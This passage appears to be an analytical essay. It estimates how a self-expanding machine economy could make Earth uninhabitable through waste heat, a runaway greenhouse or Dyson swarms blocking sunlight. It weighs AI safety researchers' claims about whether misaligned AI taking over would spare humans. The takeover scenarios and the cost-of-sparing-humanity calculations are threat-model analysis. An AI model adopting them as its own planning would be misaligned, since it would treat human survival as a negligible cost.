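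As the industry grows, sealing its equipment takes more energy, but removing the oxygen from the atmosphere doesn't, because the atmosphere stays the same size. If the buildings covered all the world's land and lost 1% of their nitrogen every day, sealing them would take about 150 years to use as much energy as removing the oxygen. People would already have no land left by the time removing the oxygen saved energy.

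A machine economy would benefit modestly from limiting corrosive fumes and carbon dioxide, which slowly removes the alkalinity that protects steel inside concrete. Carbon monoxide poisons people but does not damage steel, so limiting it would bring no similar benefit.

### The Great Oxidation

Living things have changed the air drastically before. Between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago, oxygen built up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Cyanobacteria, microbes that split water to use its hydrogen, released the oxygen as waste. A commenter under *The Control Problem* suggested that machines might displace living things in the same way that oxygen-breathing life is thought to have wiped out most earlier life.

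There is very good evidence that oxygen rose. Older rocks contain an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air has almost no oxygen, and the mixture disappears from younger rocks. The evidence for mass death is much weaker. Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan, who called the event an "oxygen holocaust" in *Microcosmos* (1986), inferred the deaths mainly from the fact that oxygen poisons many microbes today. Microbes of that age left too few recognisable fossils for anyone to tell which kinds disappeared.

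Some of the harm may have been indirect. Oxygen destroys methane, a greenhouse gas that probably helped keep the early Earth warm, and severe ice ages occurred around the time oxygen levels rose. Geologists still disagree about whether the oxygen came early enough to cause them. If it did, this waste gas may have done more damage by cooling the planet than by poisoning organisms. Carbon dioxide today would also do more damage by changing the temperature than by poisoning organisms.

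Many microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen survived in places it didn't reach, and their descendants still live in mud, deep rock and the guts of animals. Others evolved defences or began to use oxygen themselves. They had millions of years to adapt and could reproduce within days, whereas people have only about four generations in a century.

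## Waste heat from an economy that keeps doubling on Earth

An industry that emitted no carbon dioxide or toxic fumes could still warm the Earth, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. This direct heating is tiny today, but it grows with energy use. If energy use doubled every year, the heat would reach lethal levels in about ten years.

### Why clean power still warms the planet

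Machines turn most of the energy they use into heat. A processor converts its electricity to heat almost at once. A robot that raises and lowers a steel beam heats its joints and brakes through friction, and the light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. Some processes store energy or send it off the planet instead. Smelting aluminium stores about 31 million joules in each kilogram of metal, which become heat only when the metal corrodes or burns, and a laser pointed at the sky sends energy into space. But most industry does neither on a large scale.

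The Earth gets rid of heat almost entirely by radiating infrared light into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so extra heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used this balance to estimate how long a civilisation on an Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use. In its simplest form the balance is

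S(1 − a)/4 + q = εσT⁴.

The left side is the heat an average square metre of the planet takes in, and the right side is the heat it gives off.

- *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²). Dividing by 4 spreads it over the whole globe, including the night side.
- *a* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- *q* is waste heat.
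- *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin, now about 288 K (15 °C).
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴.
- ε is the share of the surface's radiation that gets past the greenhouse gases. It has to be about 0.61 for the two sides to balance today.

Balbi and Lingam put *q* at about 0.04 W/m², while absorbed sunlight supplies 238. If energy use rises to *n* times today's level and nothing else changes, the temperature becomes

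T = 288 × (1 + 0.04n/238)^¼.

| Energy use | Waste heat | Warming | Doublings | Doubling every 70 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 4 W/m² | 1.2 °C | 6.6 | 465 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 1,000 times | 40 W/m² | 11 °C | 10.0 | 700 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 times | 400 W/m² | 80 °C | 13.3 | 930 years | 13 years | 13 months |

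Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by 1% a year, doubling every 70 years, a planet like Earth would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years. They set one threshold at about 6 °C of warming, for harm to living things, and another at about 42 °C, for the eventual loss of liquid water. By the formula above, warming would reach the first threshold when energy use had grown about 500-fold, after roughly 630 years, and the second when it had grown about 4,300-fold, after roughly 840 years.

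With slow growth, more than two centuries pass between one row of the table and the next. If energy use doubles every year, the gap is just over three years, which is often less time than it takes to build one large power station.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula holds ε and *a* fixed, but both would fall as the planet warmed. Each degree of warming lets the air hold about 7% more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which lowers ε. Melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which lowers *a*. A hundredfold rise in energy use would add 4 W/m², about as much as doubling carbon dioxide, so the warming would be closer to 3 °C than to the 1.2 °C in the table.

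Lethal heat would therefore arrive earlier. Once a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads about 35 °C, sweat can no longer carry away the roughly 100 watts of heat a resting person produces, and even a healthy person in the shade would die within hours. Sherwood and Huber estimate that 11 or 12 °C of warming would bring such conditions to most inhabited places. In the simple formula, that much warming requires a thousandfold rise in energy use. With the feedbacks, it requires about 375 times today's use, or 8.6 doublings.

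The oceans, however, would delay the warming, because they heat up slowly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the climate's effective heat capacity as about 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree. If energy use doubled every year until it was a thousand times today's, the heat released along the way would have warmed the planet by only about 2 °C. With monthly doublings, the figure is 0.2 °C. The delay would last a few doublings, but it would also hide the danger, because the measured warming would be a small fraction of the warming still to come. Land heats faster than the sea, so people would have less time than the global average suggests.

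If the machines stopped, their waste heat would stop that day and the planet could start to cool, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

Zhu and Zhu also use their heat capacity figure to claim that humanity has at most 6.5 years before an ecological collapse. They take the heat needed for another 0.3 °C of warming, which would bring the total to 1.5 °C, and divide it by the rate at which the Earth is now gaining heat, 1.36 W/m². They describe this gain as waste heat, but direct waste heat equals only about 3% of it. Most of the gain is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, so the calculation mainly describes ordinary climate change. Passing 1.5 °C would not by itself make the Earth uninhabitable.

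The formula also spreads the heat evenly over the globe, whereas real industry would cluster. A gigawatt data centre today might warm the ground around it by a fraction of a degree. An industry using a thousand times as much energy as the world uses today, on 1% of the Earth's surface, would release 4,000 W/m² there, about four times the strength of noon sunshine. People nearby would be in danger much earlier than the table implies. People on other continents would have more time, until winds and currents carried the heat to them.

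### Fusion, fission and solar panels

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise stay in atomic nuclei. Fission plants turn about a third of their heat into electricity, and fusion plants that drove steam turbines would probably do little better. Each unit of electricity therefore adds about three units of heat to the planet, two at the plant and one where somebody uses the power.

Solar power seems to avoid this. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already flowing through the climate. For wind that is nearly right. Solar panels, however, are dark, and they absorb light that paler ground would have reflected back into space. Balbi and Lingam count the change in albedo as a source of heating, and they reach their limit of about 1,000 years whether the energy comes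 from the star or from the planet. Per unit of electricity, the extra heat is

h = (a_g − a_p)/e,

where *a_g* is the albedo of the ground, *a_p* that of the panel, and *e* the share of sunlight that the panel turns into electricity. The table uses 0.1 for *a_p* and 0.2 for *e*, with typical values for each kind of ground.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion with steam turbines | 3 |
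| Panels on pale desert sand (*a_g* = 0.4) | 1.5 |
| Panels on cropland (*a_g* = 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Panels over dark forest (*a_g* = 0.12) | 0.1 |

These solar figures are slightly too high, because air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. The forest figure also omits the carbon that clearing the trees would release. Even so, panels in a bright desert, which seems the least harmful place for them, heat the planet about half as much as a reactor producing the same electricity.

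Solar power is safer mainly because an industry would run out of land for panels. At the yield of the solar farm in the earlier maize example, panels across all the world's land would supply about 85 times today's energy use. They would add roughly 2 W/m² of heat, enough for perhaps 1.5 °C of warming. Denser and more efficient panels could raise the output several times, but people would lose their land to panels long before the heat killed them.

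By the figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), all the coal, oil, gas and conventional uranium would last about one year at a thousand times today's energy use. Breeder reactors running on uranium from seawater could supply energy at that rate for centuries, though nobody extracts that uranium commercially. The paper estimates that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to yield 1.6 × 10³¹ joules by fusion, which would last 25 million years at the same rate.

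Industry on the ground could therefore cause lethal heating only with fusion or very advanced fission. No company yet sells electricity from fusion. If fusion stayed impractical, a growing industry would probably turn to collecting sunlight in space before it had enough power to overheat the Earth's surface.

### How fast machine industry could double

According to Nachtrieb and Smith, world energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, doubling about every 32 years. Data centres' electricity use has recently grown by 15% a year, a rate that doubles it in less than five years. Nachtrieb and Smith find that if the world's whole energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years. They call this the "Kelvin Limit".

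That is too soon for the growth they describe, because the 15% growth is only in data centres, which start from a very small share of the total. Starting from data centres' present electricity use, 15% growth would take about 105 years to reach the same limit. On the other hand, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached 100 °C.

Neither growth rate is much of a guide to an industry that builds its own workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for that case. Binder assumes AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive price, and can therefore operate robots too, but no other new technology. He uses American government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with data on the equipment and buildings each holds.

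The calculation looks for the mix of industries that can expand together fastest. A simplified version is

x = Ax + (d + g)Kx,

where *x* lists each industry's yearly output, *A* the materials and services that a unit of output uses up, *K* the equipment and buildings it needs, *d* the share of these that wears out each year, and *g* the growth rate. Nothing is left over for consumers. For a single industry, imagine that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and needs 60 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. Then *g* is 0.73, and output doubles in about 11 months.

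Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because new factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

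*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses much faster growth, including the case for doubling times as short as a week. Both are researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe an "industrial explosion" in three phases, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then machines build more machines by themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

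Living things show that physics allows weekly doubling. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in two or three days using sunlight, water and dissolved minerals. But duckweed doesn't have to make chips or turbines, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. Weekly doubling of machine industry is therefore much more speculative than Binder's estimate.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
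|---|---|---|
| World energy use, 1964 to 2024 | 32 years | About 320 years |
| Data centres' electricity, last five years | 4.6 years | 46 years |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels (Binder) | Nearly 2 years | Nearly 20 years |
| Automated economy with today's methods (Binder) | About 1 year | 10 years |
| Fastest case (Davidson and MacAskill) | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Binder measures physical output rather than energy, so the last three rows assume that the energy needed per unit of output stays the same. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would delay reaching each temperature in the first table by 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years for an industry that doubles annually.

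Computing has far more room to improve. In the second part of their essay, Zhu and Zhu note that today's chips use about 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for each operation. If chips reached that minimum, computing could double 17 times without producing more heat. They doubt that chips will get close, because the minimum applies only to very slow computation. Also, as chips improved, an industry that wanted as much computing as possible would probably run more of them rather than use less energy.

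### Materials, construction and energy as brakes

Robot production is growing from a low base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that total robot output doubles about every three years. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that number has been doubling every six months. The supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast spin into slow, forceful movement, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, but Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

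Binder accepts that the first few doublings would be slow, because the machine tools for building robots are also scarce. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in about 14 years from the start of the boom. If it doubled every two years after the first six, the same growth would take about 22 years.

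Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder doesn't expect other minerals to stop growth, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. That is plausible for the first several doublings but less certain later, and Binder says his growth estimate leaves out the rising cost of depleted deposits. At a thousand times today's steel production, industry would use up all the iron in known ore reserves, about 85 billion tonnes, in a little over two weeks. It could get more from ordinary rock, which contains several per cent iron, but it would have to dig and process far more material for each tonne of metal, which would slow growth and release more heat per tonne.

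The energy industry also has to spend energy on its own expansion. Let τ be the number of years a power source takes to repay the energy that went into building it, and *L* the number of years that construction takes. An industry that devoted all its energy to new power sources would grow at the rate *g* for which

g·τ = e^(−gL),

because the plants it finishes today draw on the smaller energy supply of *L* years ago. Solar panels repay their energy in roughly a year. With no construction delay they could therefore double every eight months at best. A two-year delay stretches this to 20 months, and a five-year delay, common for nuclear plants, to more than two and a half years. These are lower limits, since a real industry would also need energy for mines, factories and computers.

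By the same formula, weekly doubling would require power sources that take almost no time to build and generate as much energy as their construction used in about ten days. No existing power source comes close, so this growth rate would require an entirely different kind of manufacturing, such as the atom-by-atom assembly in the last phase that Davidson and MacAskill describe.

Nachtrieb and Smith suggest two constraints specific to AI that could slow growth in demand for data centres. Scarce electricity could make AI services less profitable, and developers may run out of good human-written text for training larger models. But once machines could replace human workers in mines and factories, economic growth would no longer depend much on selling AI services, and the supply of training text would matter less.

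These limits make yearly doubling look optimistic for the first decade and weekly doubling look remote, but they do much less to prevent an eventual thousandfold rise in energy use. Even if it doubled only every five years, energy use would grow a thousandfold in 50 years.

### Lethal warming and boiling oceans

A thousandfold rise in energy use would warm the Earth by about 10 °C, according to a rough calculation that ignores the greenhouse effect. That much warming could kill most people, but the oceans would stay liquid. People who worry about advanced AI sometimes speak of machines "boiling the oceans", and they often base this phrase on the same calculation.

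Evaporating the oceans would take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules. An industry using a thousand times as much energy as the world does today would need 5,500 years to supply that much heat, even if none of it escaped into space. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, the total used would reach that amount after about 22 years. By then annual use would be roughly four million times today's, more than 400 times the energy in the sunlight that strikes the Earth each year.

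Some of the ocean would still be liquid after the surface reached 100 °C, the temperature that defines Nachtrieb and Smith's Kelvin Limit. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that evaporating water adds weight to the atmosphere. The added pressure raises the boiling point, as in a pressure cooker, so liquid water can remain up to 374 °C.

A runaway greenhouse is a more realistic way to lose the oceans. With ordinary water-vapour feedback, a warmer planet still sends more heat into space, though less than it would if the air were dry. In a very wet atmosphere, only heat from the upper air reaches space, because the vapour below blocks the rest. Further warming thickens the vapour near the ground but hardly changes the temperature of the upper layer, so the outflow stops rising. If the planet keeps absorbing more heat than this maximum, it warms until the oceans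 have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 K.

Goldblatt and Watson cite estimates of 290 and 310 W/m² for the maximum. *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates* (Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) gives a later calculation of 282 W/m². The Earth now emits 239 W/m². Waste heat would narrow this gap, because heat released on a planet counts towards the maximum just as absorbed sunlight does. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) makes this point about distant planets heated internally by their stars' gravity.

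If Earth kept absorbing the same amount of sunlight, waste heat would close the gap at roughly 1,100 to 1,800 times today's energy use. But a warming planet absorbs more sunlight as ice melts and water vapour builds up, so the multiple would be lower.

*Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte et al., 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model that included clouds and dry air, and gradually increased the sunlight. Clouds formed at higher altitudes, where they trapped more heat, but dry air over the subtropics let more heat escape than simpler models allow. The runaway began when average sunlight rose from 341 to 375 W/m². At today's albedo, the Earth would absorb about 24 of the extra 34 W/m², and waste heat would match that at about 600 times present energy use. The conversion is rough because sunlight falls mostly on the tropics,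 while industry could be anywhere.

The 80 °C in the first table is misleading because an ocean-covered planet would probably enter a runaway greenhouse well before its energy use grew 10,000-fold. The simple formula would then no longer apply.

If the Earth took in 10 W/m² more than it could emit, a runaway greenhouse would take more than 20,000 years to evaporate the oceans. People would die at the beginning of that period unless they could live and grow food in cooled buildings. The planet could recover if the machines stopped early enough, but it might not once the oceans had evaporated. Goldblatt and colleagues found that a steam atmosphere would absorb 294 W/m² of today's sunlight and emit only 282, so the planet would stay hot even after every machine had shut down.

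The industry could also offset its heat by shading the planet. Blocking about a sixth of the sunlight would cancel a thousandfold rise in energy use, but crops would get less light. Goldblatt and Watson doubt this would work for long, because reflective particles soon fall out of the upper atmosphere and sunshades in space might need too much maintenance.

Machine industry would have little reason of its own to prevent the first lethal warming. Solar panels lose about 0.4% of their output for each degree of warming, so 12 °C would reduce their output by roughly 5%. The ideal efficiency of a turbine using steam at 600 K would fall from 50% to 48% if its cooling water warmed from 300 to 312 K. At 80 °C of warming, though, ordinary chips could hardly shed heat into the air. An industry run only to protect its own equipment would therefore have reason to halt the warming somewhere between 12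 and 80 °C, when much of the Earth was already too hot for people.

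## Sunlight after machines surround the Sun

Industry in space could grow far beyond the size at which its waste heat would overheat the Earth if it were on the ground. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly 20 trillion times as much power as people use now. To capture most of it, machines would need a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun, which could block the sunlight crops need.

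The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), as something astronomers might find around other stars. Centauri Dreams, a website about space exploration, quotes his description of "a loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". Dyson thought the solid shell that many people picture would be unstable.

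A swarm of machines could enclose the Sun without anyone deciding that it should. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) suggests that a swarm might thicken gradually, as a growing forest closes its canopy. People have put about 0.1 km² of solar panels into orbit so far. Covering a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about 59 doublings of that area.

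### Earth's share of the Sun's light

Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)².

With *R* = 6,371 km and *d* = 149.6 million km, this fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, treats it as the share of the Sun's output that machines would give up by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares asking them to leave that gap to asking a man with $170 billion for $77.

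The figure is right for the amount of sunlight that falls on Earth. It is also the amount the swarm would give up by leaving Earth lit, but only if the swarm can use all the rest. That is easy for collectors beyond Earth's orbit and hard for collectors near the Sun.

### A gap wide enough for the whole Sun

SPS Observer's *Watt How Much Energy Is There* (2025) notes that the Sun looks about half a degree wide from Earth. To keep that whole disc visible and leave Earth in full sunlight, a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need a gap about 858,000 km wide, or 67 times the width of Earth. A gap sized only to match the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth receives would be about 4,900 km wide. People would see a tiny patch of the Sun through it and get a thirty-thousandth of normal sunlight, roughly as much as thirteen full Moons give.

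For collectors at distance *r* from the Sun, whose own radius is *R*ₛ, half the width of the gap is

w = Rₛ(1 − r/d) + R(r/d).

A gap that moves with Earth takes up (w/2r)² of the swarm. A strip that stays empty all year takes up w/r.

| Distance of collectors from the Sun | Width of gap | Share of the swarm in a moving gap | Share in a permanent strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's | 1.25 million km | 440 parts per million | 4.2% |
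| Mercury's | 858,000 km | 14 parts per million | 0.74% |
| Nine tenths of Earth's | 151,000 km | 0.08 parts per million | 0.06% |

If the Sun were a point, the open strip would take up only about 0.004% of the swarm. Because the Sun has width, a swarm at Mercury's distance needs a strip about 170 times larger. Wright finds that small, hot swarms generally make the best use of material, but these swarms also need the widest gaps.

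Ordinary collectors could not stay out of the strip, because a free orbit lies in a plane through the centre of the Sun and so crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each circuit. The strip could be left empty only if the collectors were "statites", light sails that hover because sunlight pushes them outwards as hard as gravity pulls them in. *What are efficient Dyson spheres probably made of?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes statites as the most efficient design.

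Orbiting collectors could more simply turn edge-on to the Sun whenever they pass between it and Earth. At Mercury's distance, an average collector would spend about seven minutes a year in that position, so the moving gap would reduce the swarm's energy by 14 parts per million. That is still 30,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches Earth, because nearly all the light passing through the gap would miss Earth. More collectors farther out could catch that light, but they would add about 0.04% to the swarm's area to recover 0.0014% of its energy.

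Lighting Earth artificially would take less energy than leaving a gap in the swarm near the Sun. One LessWrong commenter thought that an AI willing to spare Earth would probably beam some replacement sunlight to it. Suppose the swarm turned a third of its sunlight into electricity, and lamps turned half of that into light. Replacing all of Earth's sunlight would then take six times Earth's share, or about 2.7 billionths of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore fairly close if the swarm uses good lamps, though it is far too low if the swarm leaves a gap near the Sun.

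Whichever method the builders chose, they would have to maintain it. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out that operators can actively manage a swarm but not a rigid shell. If they stopped managing the swarm, broken collectors would drift into the gap and slowly darken Earth, although nobody had changed the plan.

### How late the light would fade

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the best-known construction plan. Machines would mine Mercury, turn the metal into mirrors and launch them into orbit to power more mining. Dismantling the planet would take 31 years and 85 days, according to the estimate quoted in the LessWrong discussion.

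Because each round of collectors powers a bigger one, most of the collectors are built near the end. On this schedule, Earth's sunlight would hardly change for 27 years. It would fall by a few per cent in the 28th year, and most of the loss would come in the last two or three years. Any evenly spread swarm that keeps doubling would follow a similar pattern, since a swarm that covers 1% of the sky around the Sun is less than seven doublings from covering all of it. Satellites already track changes of about 0.1% in the Sun's brightness, so people might notice the swarm three or four doublings before it reached 1%.

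Thirty-one years is probably too fast, because Mercury would have to shed the heat of all that machinery. At 600 K, its whole surface can radiate about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ watts. Over 31 years, that comes to 0.03% of the energy needed to pull the planet apart, so the launchers could waste almost none of their energy as heat. Mirrors made of thin foil would require launching much less material. Armstrong and Sandberg expected them to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held open by struts. If these mirrors used 0.3% of Mercury, and launching them wasted a tenth of the energy as heat on the ground, the work could be finished in about fifty years without exceeding the heat limit.

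An unevenly spread swarm could darken the Earth much sooner. A belt of collectors in the plane of Earth's orbit, as wide as the gap in the table, would catch only 0.74% of the Sun's output but hide the whole Sun from Earth. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion calculated that Mercury contains enough material to build a fifth of such a belt at a thickness of one metre, and guessed that people could survive losing a fifth of their sunlight, though with "immense casualties". If the belt were made of foil a thousandth of a millimetre thick, all of it could be built from about five millionths of Mercury.

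How long a belt shades Earth also depends on its tilt. Mercury's orbit is tilted 7° from Earth's, and an equally wide belt in that plane would shade Earth only twice a year, for about two weeks each time. Whether the first 1% of a swarm ruined harvests could therefore depend on its orbit, which a builder indifferent to humans would choose for other reasons.

### Dark without being frozen

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that the living world "will freeze over" when an AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere or rips it apart. The two cases are very different because collectors don't destroy the energy in sunlight. A swarm that runs computers turns nearly all of that energy into heat and, like the Earth, has to radiate as much as it takes in. Dyson expected astronomers to see a dark object giving off as much energy as the star inside it, but as infrared.

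If the swarm were inside Earth's orbit and radiated equally in all directions, Earth would still receive 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun, as it does now. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be at about 630 K, slightly too cool to glow visibly. From Earth it would be a dark disc 45° across, about ninety times as wide as the Sun looks today, and people would feel its warmth.

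Infrared would warm the Earth differently from sunlight. Visible light passes through the air and heats the ground, while greenhouse gases slow the escape of heat. The same gases would absorb much of the swarm's infrared high in the air, so most of the greenhouse effect would be lost. On the other hand, clouds, snow and sand reflect about 30% of sunlight but very little infrared. If Earth absorbed all of it and the greenhouse effect disappeared, the average temperature would be

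T = (1,361 / 4σ)^¼ = 278 K,

or about 5 °C, where σ is the constant from the waste heat formula. That is 10 °C colder than today. It would bring ice to much of the land now under crops, but the tropics would probably stay unfrozen.

Plants would still die. They use light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, and the swarm's radiation would peak near 4,600 nanometres. A photon at that peak would carry about a seventh of the energy of a photon of red light, too little to drive photosynthesis. According to Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, plants, plankton and solar panels together use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the Earth's surface, but crops couldn't live on 0.5% of normal light because a leaf captures only a small part of the light that falls on it.

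Stored food would last some months. After that, people would need to grow crops under lamps. Eight billion people burn about 800 billion watts of food energy. If lamps and crops turned 2% of electricity into food, feeding everyone would take about twice as much energy as the world now uses for all purposes, and solar panels on the ground would supply none of it.

### When Earth would freeze or overheat

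Earth would freeze if much of the Sun's energy never came its way as heat. That could happen if the machines

- beamed energy out of the solar system, for example to push spacecraft to other stars;
- used it to lift matter out of the Sun, which stores the energy instead of releasing it as heat;
- sent power to machines far beyond Earth's orbit, which would release the heat there; or
- pointed their radiators away from Earth.

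If a share *x* of the usual energy still reached Earth, the formula above would give a temperature of 278·*x*^¼ K. Losing a third of the energy would bring the average to about −22 °C, and losing 90% would bring it to about −117 °C. A participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed −60 °C for the loss of a third, assuming that a swarm with an efficiency of one third would radiate only the other two thirds. Another replied that a swarm used for computing radiates everything it captures. Even a 1.5% cut in sunlight would cool the Earth by about 1 °C, according to Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023), which discusses shading the Earth on purpose.

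Soares's second case, ripping the Sun apart, therefore does lead to freezing. Lifting all the Sun's matter with the Sun's own energy would take more than ten million years, but Earth would go cold near the beginning, as soon as most of that energy went into the lifting. The land would freeze within weeks and the surface of the sea within months, though water would stay liquid under the ice for thousands of years. *On Eating the Sun* expects people to dismantle the Sun even if they stay in charge. A commenter objected that most people will want to keep living on Earth, but an industry indifferent to people would not have that reason to leave the Sun intact.

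Leaving a gap for sunlight could make Earth too hot instead. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, plus infrared from the rest of the swarm carrying about as much energy. It could then absorb up to 578 watts per square metre, twice what a very wet atmosphere can radiate into space, so the oceans would eventually boil away. Yudkowsky's comparison leaves out this extra heat. The builders could avoid it by laying their radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit, so that they were always edge-on to Earth, but without a gap this arrangement would freeze the planet.

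Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but they would send some of their heat back inwards. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete sphere out there would warm Earth by 140 °C. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could capture 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. It would still need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about two fifths of the mass of Mercury. To build there without overheating Earth, a machine industry would have to give up most of the Sun's energy or find a way to keep the collectors' heat from flowing inwards.

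### By-products before the swarm

Christiano considers the climate damage from rapid industrialisation on Earth, through pollution and heat, "much more important than the dyson sphere" and easier to believe. He said so in passing, in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, and gave no calculation, but the order of events supports him. Waste heat on Earth would become lethal after nine or ten doublings of today's energy use. A swarm spread evenly inside Earth's orbit would block 1% of Earth's sunlight at around the 37th doubling, and capturing all the Sun's output would take about 44.

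If energy use doubled every year, heat would kill people more than 25 years before the Sun began to dim. Dimming could come first if a fairly small industry on Earth sent its first factories to Mercury and then grew almost entirely there. Earth might then stay at a tolerable temperature until the collectors blocked its sunlight.

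## What it would cost to keep Earth habitable

A machine industry that kept its heat and pollution at levels people can survive would grow more slowly than one that did not. Two AI safety researchers have guessed at the size of this slowdown. Both expect unrestrained growth to wreck the human habitat, and both think preventing this would take a tiny share of the resources the industry could eventually use.

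### Two guesses of about a month

In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow AI systems down by "more like a month than a year", and that killing everyone would gain them between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He wrote that the delay is hard to estimate because it depends on how fast technology is advancing at the time. Soares and others at MIRI expect much faster change than he does, and he thought their views implied a delay of hours or days.

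Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, reached similar figures two years later in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks the delay would probably be under a month, and very likely under a year, and would forfeit well under a billionth of eventual resources. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He still expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AI systems take over.

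These delay figures are guesses rather than model results. Neither man compared an industry that holds back with one that doesn't, or listed the measures that would cause the month's delay. Converting a month's delay into a share of resources is more reliable because it uses astronomical measurements.

### Why time costs more than the planet

An industry that spares Earth gives up the planet's matter and sunlight and starts using other resources later. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much starlight a civilisation could collect at different scales. His estimates show how little of that starlight falls on Earth.

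| Source | Power in watts | Earth's sunlight as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | All of it |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 2 billion |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁰ |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ |

Earth also holds very little of the available matter. Its mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, and the galaxies within reach contain at least 10²¹ stars. Burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half. Christiano calls that gain a rounding error compared with the losses from delay.

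Delay causes a larger loss because if the industry leaves a month late, it reaches every galaxy a month late, and by then some of the most distant ones are out of reach.

### How many galaxies a month costs

Space is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. A spacecraft that sets out later can therefore reach fewer galaxies, however long it travels. Ord calls the region that something could still reach by leaving today at the speed of light the "affectable universe". Its radius *r* is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a grid that stretches with space, the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. The volume of a sphere is proportional to *r*³, so a short delay of τ years loses the share

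3τ / r = 3τ / 16.5 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 66 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 5.5 years | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 |

Ord rounds the yearly loss to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies. Under the formula, a month's delay falls well within Christiano's range, which corresponds to delays of two days to five and a half years. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth would hold even if the delay were 66 times his guess of a month.

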